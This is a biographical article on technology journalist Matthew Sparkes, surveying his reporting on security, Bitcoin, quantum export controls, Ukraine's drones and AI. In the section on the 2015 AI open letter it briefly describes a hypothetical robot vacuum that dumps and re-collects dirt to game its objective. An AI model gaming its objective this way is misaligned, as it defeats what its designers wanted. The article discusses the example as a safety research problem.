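# Matthew Sparkes: technology journalist at The Telegraph and New Scientist

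## Education and early reporting, from IT Pro to The Telegraph

Matthew Sparkes is a British technology journalist and a reporter at New Scientist, a London science magazine. He wrote about technology for The Telegraph in the mid-2010s. Articles under the same name appeared on IT Pro, a business technology website, in 2007 and 2008.

New Scientist began in 1956 and has nearly a million readers a week, according to its own description, which the Saudi university KAUST reproduces. The Telegraph, in full The Daily Telegraph, is a conservative British broadsheet founded in 1855. IT Pro, now spelled ITPro, publishes news and advice for people who buy and run computer systems at work.

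Most of the evidence for Sparkes's early career consists of bylines, which show what he wrote about but not his job title or contract. Bylines can also reveal a reporter's beat, or regular subject, though some beats are very wide. dmg media's *Physics/Technology Reporter*, a 2026 advertisement for a post at New Scientist, lists particle physics, mathematics, space travel, artificial intelligence and material science as subjects the reporter must be able to cover.

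### Education

Sparkes has a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science from the University of East Anglia, according to Live Forever Club's *Matthew Sparkes*, an online directory entry last updated in August 2021. Humantic AI's *Matthew Sparkes* lists a BSc from 2001 to 2004 and an MSc from 2004 to 2006 at the same university, but gives no subject for either.

Neither source is ideal. Humantic AI sells automatically generated profiles of people to sales teams, and Live Forever Club does not explain where its information comes from. The two agree, but they amount to a single source if both copied something Sparkes once posted about himself, which is possible. Nothing contradicts the degrees, though, and they would fit a reporter who later had to explain cryptography to newspaper readers.

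### The IT Pro articles

ITPro's author page, *Matthew Sparkes*, lists 23 headlines with one-line summaries, and an older ITPro page adds seven more. The site labels all of them as news except a list of ten ways to save energy in business computing. ITPro doesn't date the 30 articles, but they seem to span about a year, judging by the events they cover. Shoppers queued for the first iPhone in London in November 2007, Firefox 3.0 came out in June 2008, and the Black Hat security conference took place in August 2008.

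Security is the most common subject on the list, and one story recurs. In 2008 the American researcher Dan Kaminsky revealed a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns website names into the numeric addresses that computers use. A server called a resolver looks up each address and stores the answer for all its users. At the time, it recognised a genuine answer mainly by a number with only 65,536 possible values, so an attacker could flood it with forged answers, hoping to guess the number before the real answer arrived. Kaminsky found that an attacker could try again as often as they liked by requesting one invented name after another within the same domain. One correct guess could plant a false address for the whole domain, and the resolver would then send its users to the attacker's machine while their browsers still showed the right name.

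Sparkes followed the flaw in at least three articles as the story developed. In one, Kaminsky complained that users still lacked adequate protection. Another covered Apple's fix for its own software. A third came from Black Hat, where Kaminsky described 35 ways to exploit the flaw and called it worse than people had expected.

The older page has a report on Elcomsoft, a Russian company that had used graphics cards to crack passwords up to 25 times faster than an ordinary processor could alone. Graphics cards suit the job because their many small processors can test different guesses at the same time, and no guess depends on the result of another. Sparkes also covered the antivirus company AVG, whose LinkScanner tool had been filling websites' visitor counts with fake traffic. AVG changed the tool after webmasters complained. Sparkes also reported that errors and security holes in open source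 software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, had fallen by 16 per cent in two years.

Several articles concern organisations that lost people's data or wanted to collect more of it. Virgin Media lost a disc with the bank details of 3,000 people, and the Ministry of Defence admitted that it had lost far more laptops than it had first claimed. Sparkes also wrote twice about government plans to keep records of the public's communications. In the earlier article, ministers were considering a huge database of calls, emails and browsing sessions, and the stated reason was terrorism. In the later one, which may describe a different proposal, the police would use the information against crime in general, and health authorities and the Post Office would also have access.

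Sparkes's consumer stories are mostly about cheap laptops and phones. He covered leaked details of Dell's first netbook (a small, low-cost laptop), a new Asus machine at half the price of Apple's MacBook Air, and a shortage of the Intel chips that such laptops needed. He reported from the iPhone queue on Regent Street, where people lined up although shops across the country had the phone in stock. He later wrote that Apple could remotely disable any application on the newest iPhone.

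The other stories include an American court ruling that open source developers can sue when someone breaks their licence terms, Mozilla's dependence on Google for 85 per cent of its revenue, and a server crash at Transport for London that damaged some passengers' Oyster travel cards. A few are based on leaks or other outlets' reports, such as one about an expected takeover bid for the owner of Demon Internet. The headlines suggest that Sparkes worked on a daily news desk and covered whatever came in, but they give little indication of how deeply he reported each story.

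The Sparkes who now works at New Scientist probably wrote these articles, but no source confirms it. ITPro's author page has no biography, and the name alone is weak evidence. For example, Rankless' automatic publication list, *Matthew Sparkes*, includes a New Scientist article about quantum export rules, a paper on mortgage debt and social class, and another on home videos in children's neurology. The two papers are almost certainly by namesakes.

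The subject matter is better evidence, since the IT Pro writer and the New Scientist reporter both cover technology. The dates are also consistent with the link, though they don't establish it. Humantic AI lists a master's degree that Sparkes finished in 2006 and no job before June 2016, so he could have worked at both IT Pro and The Telegraph in the ten years between. Humantic AI's omission of IT Pro is only weak evidence against the link, because it omits The Telegraph too.

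### The Telegraph

The trade-press report *Telegraph communities editor Shane Richmond takes on new role* describes a new team, led by Richmond, that would produce technology news and reviews for The Telegraph and its website. It is unknown whether Sparkes belonged to that team, what his job title was at the paper, or when he started and left. His known articles there date from 2014 and early 2015, when he reported on an open letter about artificial intelligence research.

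The best example of his Telegraph work is "The coming digital anarchy", a June 2014 article about Bitcoin, a digital currency that runs without a central bank. Eoin Treacy (2014), in *The coming digital anarchy*, reprinted a long passage from it on an investment website. In that passage, Sparkes explains the blockchain, the shared record of who owns which bitcoins.

Sparkes starts with the difficulty that the system has to overcome. Nobody is in charge of the record, so without some way of agreeing on its contents there could be thousands of versions, each with a different account of who owns what. The solution then comes in steps:

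1. The person who is paying announces the transaction to the whole network. Sparkes compares this with a bank payment: instead of telling the bank about a £3 purchase, the buyer tells everyone.
2. Participants called miners gather that transaction together with thousands of others and bind them cryptographically into a block.
3. To complete a block, a miner has to solve a very hard cryptographic problem. The reward is a number of newly created bitcoins, and the name "miner" comes from the comparison with gold, which also demands a lot of work before it pays.
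4. The finished block goes on the end of the chain, and the network passes it around the world.

This account is clear and well ordered. A reader who has just pictured thousands of conflicting records can see why anyone would go to the trouble of mining. Sparkes also handles an awkward sourcing problem well. Bitcoin has no head office to ask for a statement, so he quotes a wiki that its users maintain and tells readers that this is perhaps as close to an official explanation as they can get.

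The hard problem, which the passage does not describe, is pure trial and error. The miner runs the block's data, plus a number the miner can vary freely, through a function that produces an unpredictable 256-bit result. The block counts only if that result falls below a threshold. If the threshold requires the result to begin with *k* zeros in binary, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2^*k*, and a miner needs 2^*k* attempts on average. Anyone else can check the answer with one calculation. Finding a valid block therefore takes far more computation than verifying it, which is why strangers can accept a block without trusting the miner who made it.

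The software adjusts the threshold about every two weeks so that a new block appears roughly every ten minutes, however many miners take part. This is what the wiki means when it describes mining as difficult by design. Each block also contains a fingerprint of the block before it, so a forger who altered an old payment would have to redo the work for that block and every later one, faster than all the other miners were extending the genuine chain.

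Sparkes goes too far at the end of the passage, where he restates the wiki's claim that mining produces a "tamper-resistant" consensus as a record that is "both public and infallible". A group that controlled more than half of the network's computing power could add blocks faster than everyone else and rewrite recent payments. The blockchain also records which cryptographic key controls some coins, not who rightfully owns them, so a stolen key works as well as a legitimate one. "Very hard to alter" would have been accurate. A newspaper explanation has to drop some detail, but this wording implied more safety than the technology offers.

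The commentary below the passage is Treacy's, not Sparkes's. Treacy argued that calling Bitcoin a currency misses the point, because the blockchain is a ledger in which anyone can record anything, and predicted that large companies would adapt it to cut costs. Treacy also noted that the travel company Expedia had announced that day it would accept bitcoin for hotel bookings.

Later in 2014, hackers released private photographs of dozens of celebrities. Sparkes wrote in *Nude Celebrity Selfies*, an article for The Telegraph, that moderators were frantically deleting the pictures and the FBI was looking for the culprits, but that nobody could ever take the images back. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, lists the article in a database under the year 1970. This is plainly an error, probably caused by software, since many computer systems count time from 1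 January 1970 and show that year when a date is missing.

The council's summary is a single sentence, so the details of the argument are unknown, but the central point is sound. Leaked photographs, like a blockchain, are hard to erase because many computers hold copies of them. A moderator who deletes one copy doesn't remove the others that people have already saved. Sparkes had presented this permanence as a strength in his June article on Bitcoin, but in the later article it made the harm to the victims irreversible.

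### From The Telegraph to New Scientist

Sparkes does not seem to have moved straight from one publication to the other. Humantic AI is the only source for the years between, and it lists these posts:

| Period | Post |
|---|---|
| June 2016 to September 2017 | Press officer, Transport for London |
| October 2017 to August 2018 | UK public relations manager, ofo |
| October 2018 to December 2020 | UK editor, YouGov |
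| From January 2021 | Technology reporter, New Scientist |

Ofo was a Chinese bicycle-sharing company, and YouGov is a polling firm. Humantic AI also lists Sparkes as a trustee of the London Cycling Campaign, a charity, from October 2018 to November 2020.

A machine assembled this history and could have mixed up two people, as Rankless appears to have done. The posts are consistent with one person's career, though, since three of the four organisations before New Scientist deal with transport in London, two of them with cycling. If the list is right, Sparkes spent a little over two years in press and public relations work, then more than two years as an editor at a polling company. The first of those employers was the body whose Oyster card failure the IT Pro writer had covered in 2008. It is not known why Sparkes left newspaper journalism or why he came back.

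Other sources give some support for the end of this sequence. The earliest New Scientist article that Live Forever Club lists under his name, about wearable sensors that draw power from sweat, dates from 13 July 2021, and by that August the directory described him as the magazine's technology reporter. So he had joined the magazine, or at least begun writing for it, by the middle of that year, but only Humantic AI gives the January date. Prowly's *Matthew Sparkes*, an entry in a database of journalists for public relations staff, still gave him that title in December 2025.

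## The subjects Sparkes covers at New Scientist

Sparkes covers a wide range of subjects at New Scientist. Prowly lists eleven of his articles from late 2025, only two of which are mainly about AI. The others include pieces on nuclear testing, a plasma eruption on a distant star, plastic that breaks down on schedule, and a book by Cory Doctorow about how technology companies have made life worse.

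Most of the shorter stories report new research and seem to draw on a paper and the scientists who wrote it. Others began when the magazine put a question to governments or police forces, and a few came from spending time with the people involved. It is hard to tell how common each kind is, because the available lists together give only about forty titles. The eleven articles Prowly lists seem to span about two months, a rate that would mean several hundred since 2021. The lists are also skewed. Live Forever Club, for instance, picks out medical devices because it is interested in long life.

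Another list comes from Slashdot, a technology news site where readers submit links for discussion. An account called MattSparkes has submitted 196 links, of which the site accepted 59, and its recent submissions summarise New Scientist stories. The account is almost certainly his, since two of the submissions match articles that carry his byline. In December 2023, however, Sparkes posted about IBM's quantum computers to praise a colleague's article, so the stories known only from Slashdot are probably his but could be by colleagues.

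### Computing and security

*Rebooting from scratch* (Sparkes, 2025), a four-page feature published on 8 November, profiles the Internet Resiliency Club, volunteers in Amsterdam who are preparing for a catastrophic failure of the internet. The club's leader, Valerie Aurora, worries that governments have no official plan for such a failure. Power cuts in Spain and Portugal earlier in 2025 had shown how quickly essential services stop.

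The engineers who would have to repair the internet after a failure normally use it to reach each other. The club is experimenting with Meshtastic, free software for cheap, low-power radios. Someone types a message on a phone, which sends it to a small radio nearby. Other radios within range repeat the message, and so do the radios within range of those, up to a set number of hops. The network needs no mast, cable or phone company. With the usual settings, it carries only about a thousand bits a second, which is enough for short texts but too slow for web pages.

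Aurora described the aim as disaster recovery in *Internet Resiliency Club update*, a talk to network operators. That is more modest than the aim in the online headline of Sparkes's article, which describes "preppers" who plan to "save us if the whole internet collapses". The radios could help a few engineers coordinate repairs, but they could not replace the internet.

An encryption story from October 2023 relied much more on one person's argument. Large quantum computers could break much of today's encryption, so the US standards agency, NIST, was choosing replacements. On 3 October the mathematician Daniel Bernstein argued on the blog cr.yp.to (2023) that NIST had badly miscalculated the strength of one candidate, Kyber-512, by multiplying two amounts of computation that it should have added. If each amount is 2^40 operations, the sum is 2^41 but the product is 2^80, which would make an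 attack look about half a trillion times harder than it is. Multiplying is correct only if an attacker has to repeat the second computation at every step of the first.

New Scientist published *Mathematician warns US spies may be weakening next-gen encryption* (2023) a week later. In print, it ran the story under Sparkes's byline and asked whether spies were sabotaging encryption. The hedging was necessary because a bad calculation, even if Bernstein was right about it, is not evidence that the National Security Agency caused it, and Bernstein had helped to design rival systems. Bernstein had a separate complaint about secrecy. He had asked NIST in March 2022 for records of its dealings with the agency and said that NIST stonewalled him. NIST kept the 512 version in the final standard, which it published in August 2024.

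Sparkes had explained Bitcoin to Telegraph readers in 2014, and at New Scientist he returned to cryptocurrency as a subject of police and intelligence work. One story he shared was based on freedom of information requests, which oblige British public bodies to release records unless an exemption applies. It showed that UK police forces had seized more than £300 million in cryptocurrency. Forces must pass half of the proceeds to central government but may spend the other half on investigations, so they have a financial reason to look for more. In another story, the exchange Bitstamp said it had given some customers' information to MI5 and MI6, Britain's domestic and foreign intelligence services. This was the first confirmation that the agencies were investigating cryptocurrency transactions.

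Sparkes also wrote for New Scientist about researchers' claims that attackers had used Pegasus, a program that secretly takes over phones, against the UK prime minister's office. MattSparkes shared a story about doubts that the American supercomputer Frontier was the first to reach exascale, or a billion billion calculations a second. Frontier topped the usual ranking, but entry is voluntary. Simon McIntosh-Smith of the University of Bristol said that intelligence agencies and some companies have good reason to stay out, and that some academic machines are never entered either.

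### Quantum technology

In his most influential quantum story, published in June 2024, Sparkes reported that the UK had restricted exports of quantum computers with more than 34 qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits. The limit rises for machines that make more errors. The government cited national security and refused to explain the numbers, which experts said made no sense.

The arithmetic supports the experts. Simulating *n* qubits exactly on an ordinary computer requires storing 2^*n* numbers. For 34 qubits, that is about 17 billion numbers, or roughly 275 gigabytes at 16 bytes each, which fits in the memory of one large server. A country that cannot import a 34-qubit machine can therefore simulate one.

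The more important follow-up, in early July, reported that France, Spain, the Netherlands and Canada had adopted the same limits as the UK. New Scientist asked dozens of governments for the scientific basis and learned only that it was secret. Slashdot's *Multiple Nations Enact Mysterious Export Controls On Quantum Computers* (2024) reports that a European Commission spokesperson said member states set such controls themselves. This ruled out an EU regulation, the obvious explanation. PC Gamer's *Multiple governments around the world have secretly agreed to restrict the export* reports that the French embassy attributed the limits to multilateral negotiations.

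The most likely forum is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. All five countries belong to it, and Milan Godin, a Belgian adviser to the EU, told New Scientist that officials were following its discussions on "the exact technical control parameters relating to quantum". But Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so a smaller group may have agreed on the numbers elsewhere.

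Tom's Hardware's *Mysterious quantum computing restrictions spread across multiple nations* is only partly right to credit New Scientist with breaking the news. An excerpt in Slashdot's *UK Imposes Mysterious Ban On Quantum Computer Exports* shows that The Telegraph, Sparkes's old paper, had covered the British controls in March and mentioned that several allies were adding their own. New Scientist added the match between the numbers and the refusal to justify them. Rankless lists a print article under Sparkes's name, "The mysterious quantum export deal", so at least this story is clearly his.

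At the end of July, DFN's *Export Restrictions for Quantum Computers* (2024) told users of Germany's research network that the identical wording pointed to secret preliminary talks. DFN may have taken that from New Scientist, but it added that governments were probably motivated by fear of what today's hardware could lead to. If so, a ban on machines with no practical use makes some sense as a way to slow down their successors. New Scientist argued in an editorial that disclosing the rationale would be better for everyone.

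An earlier story, which MattSparkes shared when IBM's largest quantum computer had 127 qubits, reported a research team's estimate of the machine that an attacker would need to steal bitcoins:

| Time allowed for the attack | Qubits needed |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.9 billion |
| 1 hour | 317 million |
| 1 day | 13 million |

The shortest deadline matters because a payment waits about ten minutes to enter the blockchain, and while it waits, other people can see the coins' public key. A thief who worked out the matching private key in that time could send the coins elsewhere.

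According to the summary, the machine would break SHA-256, but that is the wrong algorithm. Miners use SHA-256, and quantum computers have only a limited advantage against it. The researchers had studied the elliptic-curve signatures that prove who controls a coin, where the quantum advantage is far greater. The reassuring conclusion still holds, because 127 qubits was far too few to break either.

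Sparkes returned to quantum technology in November 2025 with a story about one of the most advanced quantum networks so far. The people who built the prototype thought a quantum internet was possible but said many technical problems remained.

### Engineering and medical devices

Live Forever Club lists six stories about devices, each apparently based on a newly published study. The July 2021 story is about finger-sweat sensors that run on a biofuel cell. Enzymes in the cell remove electrons from a chemical in the sweat, and the electrons flow through a circuit to a second electrode. Fingertips sweat even during sleep, so the wearer does not need to exercise to keep the sensor running.

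In December 2023 Sparkes wrote about a robotic third arm that people control with their breathing and eye movements. An extra arm is useful only if controlling it doesn't occupy an existing limb, and this method leaves both hands free. In January 2025 he reported that a paralysed man had flown a virtual drone using a brain implant. The man imagined moving his fingers, and software turned the resulting brain activity into steering commands. Live Forever Club's summary leaves out "virtual", which makes the result sound closer to everyday use than it was.

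The directory also seems to rewrite headlines, so its excitable tone is not good evidence of how Sparkes writes. It calls his November 2025 article "Mosquito mouthpart becomes a breakthrough tool", while Prowly gives the more descriptive title "Mosquito proboscis repurposed as a fine nozzle for 3D printing". The engineers could not make nozzles narrow enough for their purposes, and found that a female mosquito's proboscis, which costs less than a dollar, had the right properties. Narrow nozzles are difficult because the pressure needed to push a simple liquid through a tube at a given rate rises with 1/*r*^4, where *r* is the tube's radius. Halving the width requires sixteen times the pressure, so a very fine nozzle also has to be stiff.

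The other two stories cover DNA robots that can copy themselves and might one day deliver drugs (December 2023), and prosthetic eyes made faster with AI and a 3D printer (February 2024).

### Energy, nuclear weapons and space

Sparkes's article on nuclear testing came out in autumn 2025, after President Trump appeared to order the US to resume it. The article was analysis rather than a report of research, and its headline said that a test was unlikely despite what Trump had said. The summary credits "uneasy but effective treaties" with decades of restraint, though the treaty that bans all nuclear explosions has never come into force. The US signed it in 1996 but did not ratify it, and has refrained from explosive tests since 1992 as a matter of policy.

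He wrote about small nuclear reactors that autumn. MattSparkes had earlier shared a story about ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, whose managers had postponed its start from 2025 to 2035. Its cost had quadrupled to more than €20 billion by 2020. Some critics wanted to abandon it, arguing that the money already spent was no reason to spend more and that private fusion companies might succeed first.

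His space stories include one, also from autumn 2025, about a test of Stephen Hawking's black hole theorem, which holds that the total surface area of black holes never shrinks. For a black hole that isn't spinning, the area is proportional to the square of the mass. If two such black holes, each of mass *M*, merge, the new one must have a mass of at least √2 *M*, so the collision can radiate no more than about 29 per cent of the original total. Physicists check the theorem with gravitational waves, working out the two starting areas from the signal before the collision and the final area from the ringing afterwards.

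Sparkes also covered the first confirmed eruption of plasma from another star, about 130 light years away. Such eruptions can affect whether nearby planets could support life. A story on the MattSparkes account described NASA's plans for a Mars helicopter that would land itself from orbit and then carry instruments several kilometres a day.

### Ukraine and drone warfare

Ukraine has been a recurring subject since the Russian invasion of 2022. That spring, a story shared by MattSparkes reported that the biologist Olena Pareniuk feared losing years of work at Chernobyl, where she had been looking for bacteria that could consume radioactive waste. A group that reached the laboratories on 12 April found most of the equipment looted, damaged or destroyed. A later submission, apparently from 2026, profiles Anatoly Doroshenko, a scientist who crawls through the ruins of reactor 4 to take readings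 and samples. According to MattSparkes, he sometimes goes in once a month and comes within 8 metres of the core.

Sparkes visited a drone factory in Ukraine in early 2026 and discussed the war on the 27 February episode of New Scientist's weekly podcast, *The world, the universe and us*. The other guest was Serhii Andriev, deputy company commander in the Kraken drone regiment of Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps. The hosts, Rowan Hooper and Penny Sarchet, also included contributions from Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs the government's defence technology organisation Brave1, and Trusta, an engineer who trains drone pilots.

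The episode's central claim is that drones now make more than 80 per cent of military hits in the war. Factories produce tens of thousands of aerial and ground drones every day. Operators steer them using a screen and a handheld controller, much as in a video game, and kills earn them points they can exchange for more equipment.

The 80 per cent figure is plausible but should be treated with caution. A drone usually films its own strike, while an artillery crew may never see where a shell lands, so a count of recorded hits will favour drones. The points system gives units another reason to document every hit. All the outside speakers were also on the Ukrainian side, and Hrytseniuk's job is to promote the country's military technology. Sparkes saw production directly on his factory visit, but that could not confirm what happens at the front.

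New Scientist reports that AI increasingly guides drones and analyses targets. Guidance matters most in the last part of a flight, when jamming can cut the radio link to the pilot. If the pilot has already marked a vehicle on the screen, software on board can track it with the camera and steer the drone the rest of the way. Target analysis happens earlier, when software searches images for likely vehicles or soldiers. In both cases, a person can still decide whether to attack.

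Another story that MattSparkes shared in 2026 reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers for the first time, in a single test of ten "Terminator" drones at the front. The source was a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, which benefits from the weapon's reputation. The submission says that after years of rumours "now we know", which is too confident for an account from one such person. The account is still stronger evidence than the rumours, because the source described a particular test and said that Russian soldiers had died in it.

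## Reporting and opinions on artificial intelligence

In January 2015, almost eight years before ChatGPT came out, Sparkes was covering AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of his known work on AI is news reporting rather than opinion, and the opinions with a known date are from 2025.

### The 2015 open letter

On 13 January 2015 The Telegraph published "Top scientists call for caution over artificial intelligence", Sparkes's report on an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. The institute, a non-profit that began work in 2014, tries to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies. It had circulated the letter at its first conference, in Puerto Rico, at the start of the month.

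The text, online as the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), has four paragraphs. The signatories began with AI's recent successes, including speech recognition, image classification and machine translation. Once such abilities are good enough to sell, they wrote, even a small improvement is worth a lot of money, which attracts more investment. They expected AI's effect on society to grow and thought it was time to study how to make the technology beneficial as well as more capable.

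The letter called only for research. Its one demand of the technology was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and it did not call for a law, a pause or a limit on what companies may build. The institute has since gone much further. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* of September 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it.

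The 2015 letter devotes more space to AI's benefits than to its risks. The signatories called the benefits "huge" and suggested that AI might help to end disease and poverty, but they mentioned "potential pitfalls" only once and gave no example. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who circulated the letter, was looking for common ground between people who saw superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival and people who thought alarming press coverage was giving their field a bad name. Both groups could probably sign the letter more easily because it named no particular danger.

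The dangers appear in a longer document that went with the letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, covered unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and the legal liability of self-driving cars. They also split the technical work into four problems:

- **Verification:** proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
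- **Validity:** making sure that a system which meets those requirements doesn't behave badly anyway.
- **Security:** stopping outsiders from manipulating the system.
- **Control:** keeping meaningful human control over the system once it is running.

An AI system can pass verification but fail validity. A proof about the system has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ", where φ stands for assumptions about the world and ψ for the requirements. Even if the proof is correct, the system can be harmful if the real world violates φ or the designers chose the wrong ψ. The document's example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and collect it again. The designers should have asked for a clean floor. A proof can't catch that mistake, because nobody has a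 formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

Russell and colleagues also considered AI that could surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They compared research on its safety to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house will probably not burn down, and did not predict that such AI would arrive. This argument works only if the probability is more than negligible, and to support that they pointed to experts who had been too dismissive in the past. For example, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. His mistake is a good reason to distrust confident claims that such AI will never arrive, but it doesn't show how likely such AI is or when it might come.

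### Who signed, and what Sparkes reported

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research group at the University of Cambridge, counted more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories in its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January. The number passed 150 within days. The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures when *AI Magazine* reprinted it that winter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and the institute's website now shows 11,251.

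Most of the early signatories worked on AI, though news coverage tended to lead with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. *AI Magazine* printed the earliest names in order of signing, with Musk 37th and Hawking 46th. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, came first. The three founders of DeepMind signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, whose research underlies much of modern AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, also signed. Hawking and Musk were both advisers to the Cambridge centre and to the institute, so neither was fully independent of the campaign.

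The institute's own notice, Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, names The Telegraph in a sample of the media coverage, probably because of Sparkes's report. That report has also become a reference for later readers. The main online encyclopedia entry on the letter cites it in support of four statements:

1. Dozens of AI experts signed alongside Hawking and Musk.
2. AI could eradicate disease and poverty, but researchers must not create something unsafe or uncontrollable.
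3. People need to remain in control of AI, and AI systems must "do what we want them to do".
4. The signatories included Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, and the entrepreneurs behind DeepMind and another AI company, Vicarious.

The names are right and the quotation is in the letter, but the warning about uncontrollable AI is not. The warning fits the longer document, which has a section on control, so Sparkes may have drawn on both texts and treated them as one. The encyclopedia's editors could equally have added the warning.

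"Caution" in the headline is also a little strong for a letter whose signatories wanted AI to advance. Newspaper editors usually write the headlines, so Sparkes may not have chosen the word. Others also made the signatories' position sound more negative than it was. In a later version of the longer document, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) objected that people had called their agenda "anti-AI". Sparkes's own opinion of the letter is unknown, and reporting on it is not evidence that he agreed with it.

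### Chatbots, a robot lawyer and artificial eyes

Sparkes's next known AI story dates from 2022, after he had joined New Scientist. That June a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Lemoine compared its conversation to that of a seven- or eight-year-old and said it was afraid of being switched off. Google suspended him for breaching confidentiality.

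In *Ghost in the Machine*, the student journalist Jake Roslin quoted an article by Sparkes. Sparkes wrote that human minds are prone to take a model's abilities "as evidence of true intelligence", especially when the model is built to mimic human language. He also wrote that it "remains unclear" whether enough training data could ever lead to "the genesis of an artificial mind".

The experts New Scientist consulted were firmer about LaMDA itself. Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute, who had signed the 2015 letter, said that such models match patterns in the text they have learned from and are "not really sentient". Adrian Hilton of the University of Surrey thought Lemoine was probably treating a machine as if it were a person.

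Lemoine's transcripts were weak evidence that LaMDA had feelings. A language model learns to continue text as a person plausibly would, and people have written a great deal about being afraid to die, so LaMDA would have produced a convincing account of that fear with or without feelings. An observation supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true, and the transcripts were about equally likely either way. For the same reason, they couldn't show that LaMDA had no feelings, so Sparkes was right to leave the general question open.

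In January 2023 he reported that an AI would advise a defendant in court. The plan belonged to Joshua Browder, the British founder of DoNotPay, an American company that offered automated help with consumer disputes. Smithsonian Magazine's *The First 'A.I. Lawyer' Will Help Defendants Fight Speeding Tickets* credits Sparkes's story and describes the scheme, which would have worked like this:

1. The defendant wears an earpiece with a Bluetooth connection.
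2. The software receives live audio of the hearing.
3. A language model composes a legal argument, or stays silent if no answer is needed.
4. The defendant repeats the model's words to the judge exactly.

Two people with speeding tickets had agreed to take part, and DoNotPay promised to cover any fines. Browder had looked for courts where the plan was "not outright illegal". Some courts allow hearing aids, and some hearing aids use Bluetooth, so he reasoned that an earpiece would be acceptable too. He kept the location of the first hearing secret in case the judge found out and stopped it.

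The hearing, due on 22 February, never took place as planned. Michigan Public (2023) reported on 25 January that Browder had dropped the effort after bar associations, which regulate lawyers, threatened him with prosecution and possible jail time. The US Federal Trade Commission later complained that DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" service had not performed as advertised. Techdirt reported that a proposed settlement required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, stop misleading people and tell certain subscribers about the case.

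New Scientist's headline, *AI legal assistant will help defendant fight a speeding case in court*, survives as the title of a University of Sheffield news item in which the computer scientist Nikos Aletras called for careful thought about AI in the legal system. "Will help" was too confident, because the event was still weeks away, its legality was doubtful, and the person promising it had a product to sell. "Plans to help" would have remained accurate after the event was cancelled. Smithsonian Magazine also repeated a claim from New Scientist that DoNotPay had trained the model to argue from facts instead of inventing things to win. That claim deserved more doubt, since training can make a language model invent less but can't guarantee that what it produces is true.

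The story about prosthetic eyes, which Live Forever Club dates to 27 February 2024, covered a more straightforward success for AI. Live Forever Club says the new eyes look natural and are comfortable, and that more people could get them. Traditionally, a specialist takes a mould of the patient's eye socket, shapes the prosthesis by hand and paints it to match the other eye. AI can do much of the design and a 3D printer much of the manufacturing, which saves skilled labour. Safety is also much easier to assess than it is for a chatbot, because a specialist can inspect each eye before anyone wears it.

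Sparkes's known AI reporting from 2026 comes from the war in Ukraine, where he visited a drone factory. None of his known AI stories is about legislation or tests for dangerous abilities in new models, but few of his articles are listed anywhere, so he may have covered those subjects too.

### The AI bubble

By 2025 many investors and economists were asking whether AI was a bubble, meaning that investment had exceeded what the technology would earn and that prices would fall sharply. That August, Sparkes asked on the social network Bluesky what all the data centres would be used for after a crash. In October he argued in an article that AI would survive the end of the bubble.

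The distinction is sound, because a share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, and it can collapse while the company's product still works. Many internet companies failed after the crash of 2000, but people kept using the internet, and some of the surviving companies became enormous. A crash in AI would not erase existing models or the published research behind them, and anyone with a copy of a freely downloadable model could keep running it.

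A crash could slow the arrival of better models for years without ending AI, because training a leading model is very expensive and the companies that do it depend on investors' money. It could also leave a good deal of waste, so Sparkes's question about data centres is useful. Fibre-optic cables from the 1990s boom stayed useful for decades. A data centre's building and power connection may last as long, but the chips inside, which account for much of the cost, can become outdated within a few years. Cheap second-hand computing power might help universities and small companies if they could afford the electricity.

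The boom was still going in late 2026, but its financing had become riskier. AI companies at first paid for most of their expansion from the cash their businesses produced. By 2026 the bond market had become their main source of money, and they had taken on a further $3 trillion or so in commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets. They must repay what they borrowed even if demand disappoints and they stop expanding.

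Critics also worry about circular deals. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion even though no outside customer has paid for anything. This can be a reasonable way to finance growth while real demand is rising, but if demand falls, the chipmaker loses both the investment and the sales. Sparkes's argument is about what would happen after a crash, so it has not yet been tested.

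### Robotaxis and his own view of AI

Sparkes has said that he has spent years covering "AI's pratfalls", meaning its embarrassing and usually comic mistakes. The description fits the stories about LaMDA and the robot lawyer, although people made most of the mistakes in both. The remark suggests that he is a sceptical reporter, but it doesn't show whether he thinks AI is dangerous.

His most personal known article on the subject, from August 2025, is about self-driving taxis in London. In it he compares AI's errors with those of human drivers. This is a better test than whether a self-driving taxi ever makes mistakes, because the passenger's alternative is a human driver, who also makes mistakes.

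The comparison is difficult because fatal crashes are rare, with about five deaths for every billion miles driven in Britain. If robotaxis killed people at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing no deaths in *n* miles would be roughly e^(−*rn*), which falls below 5 per cent once *rn* reaches 3. At the British rate, that takes about 600 million miles. A company's cars could therefore drive tens of millions of miles without a death, and this would still not show that they were less deadly than ordinary ones. Injuries and minor collisions are much more common, so their rates can be compared after fewer miles, but they only measure less serious accidents.

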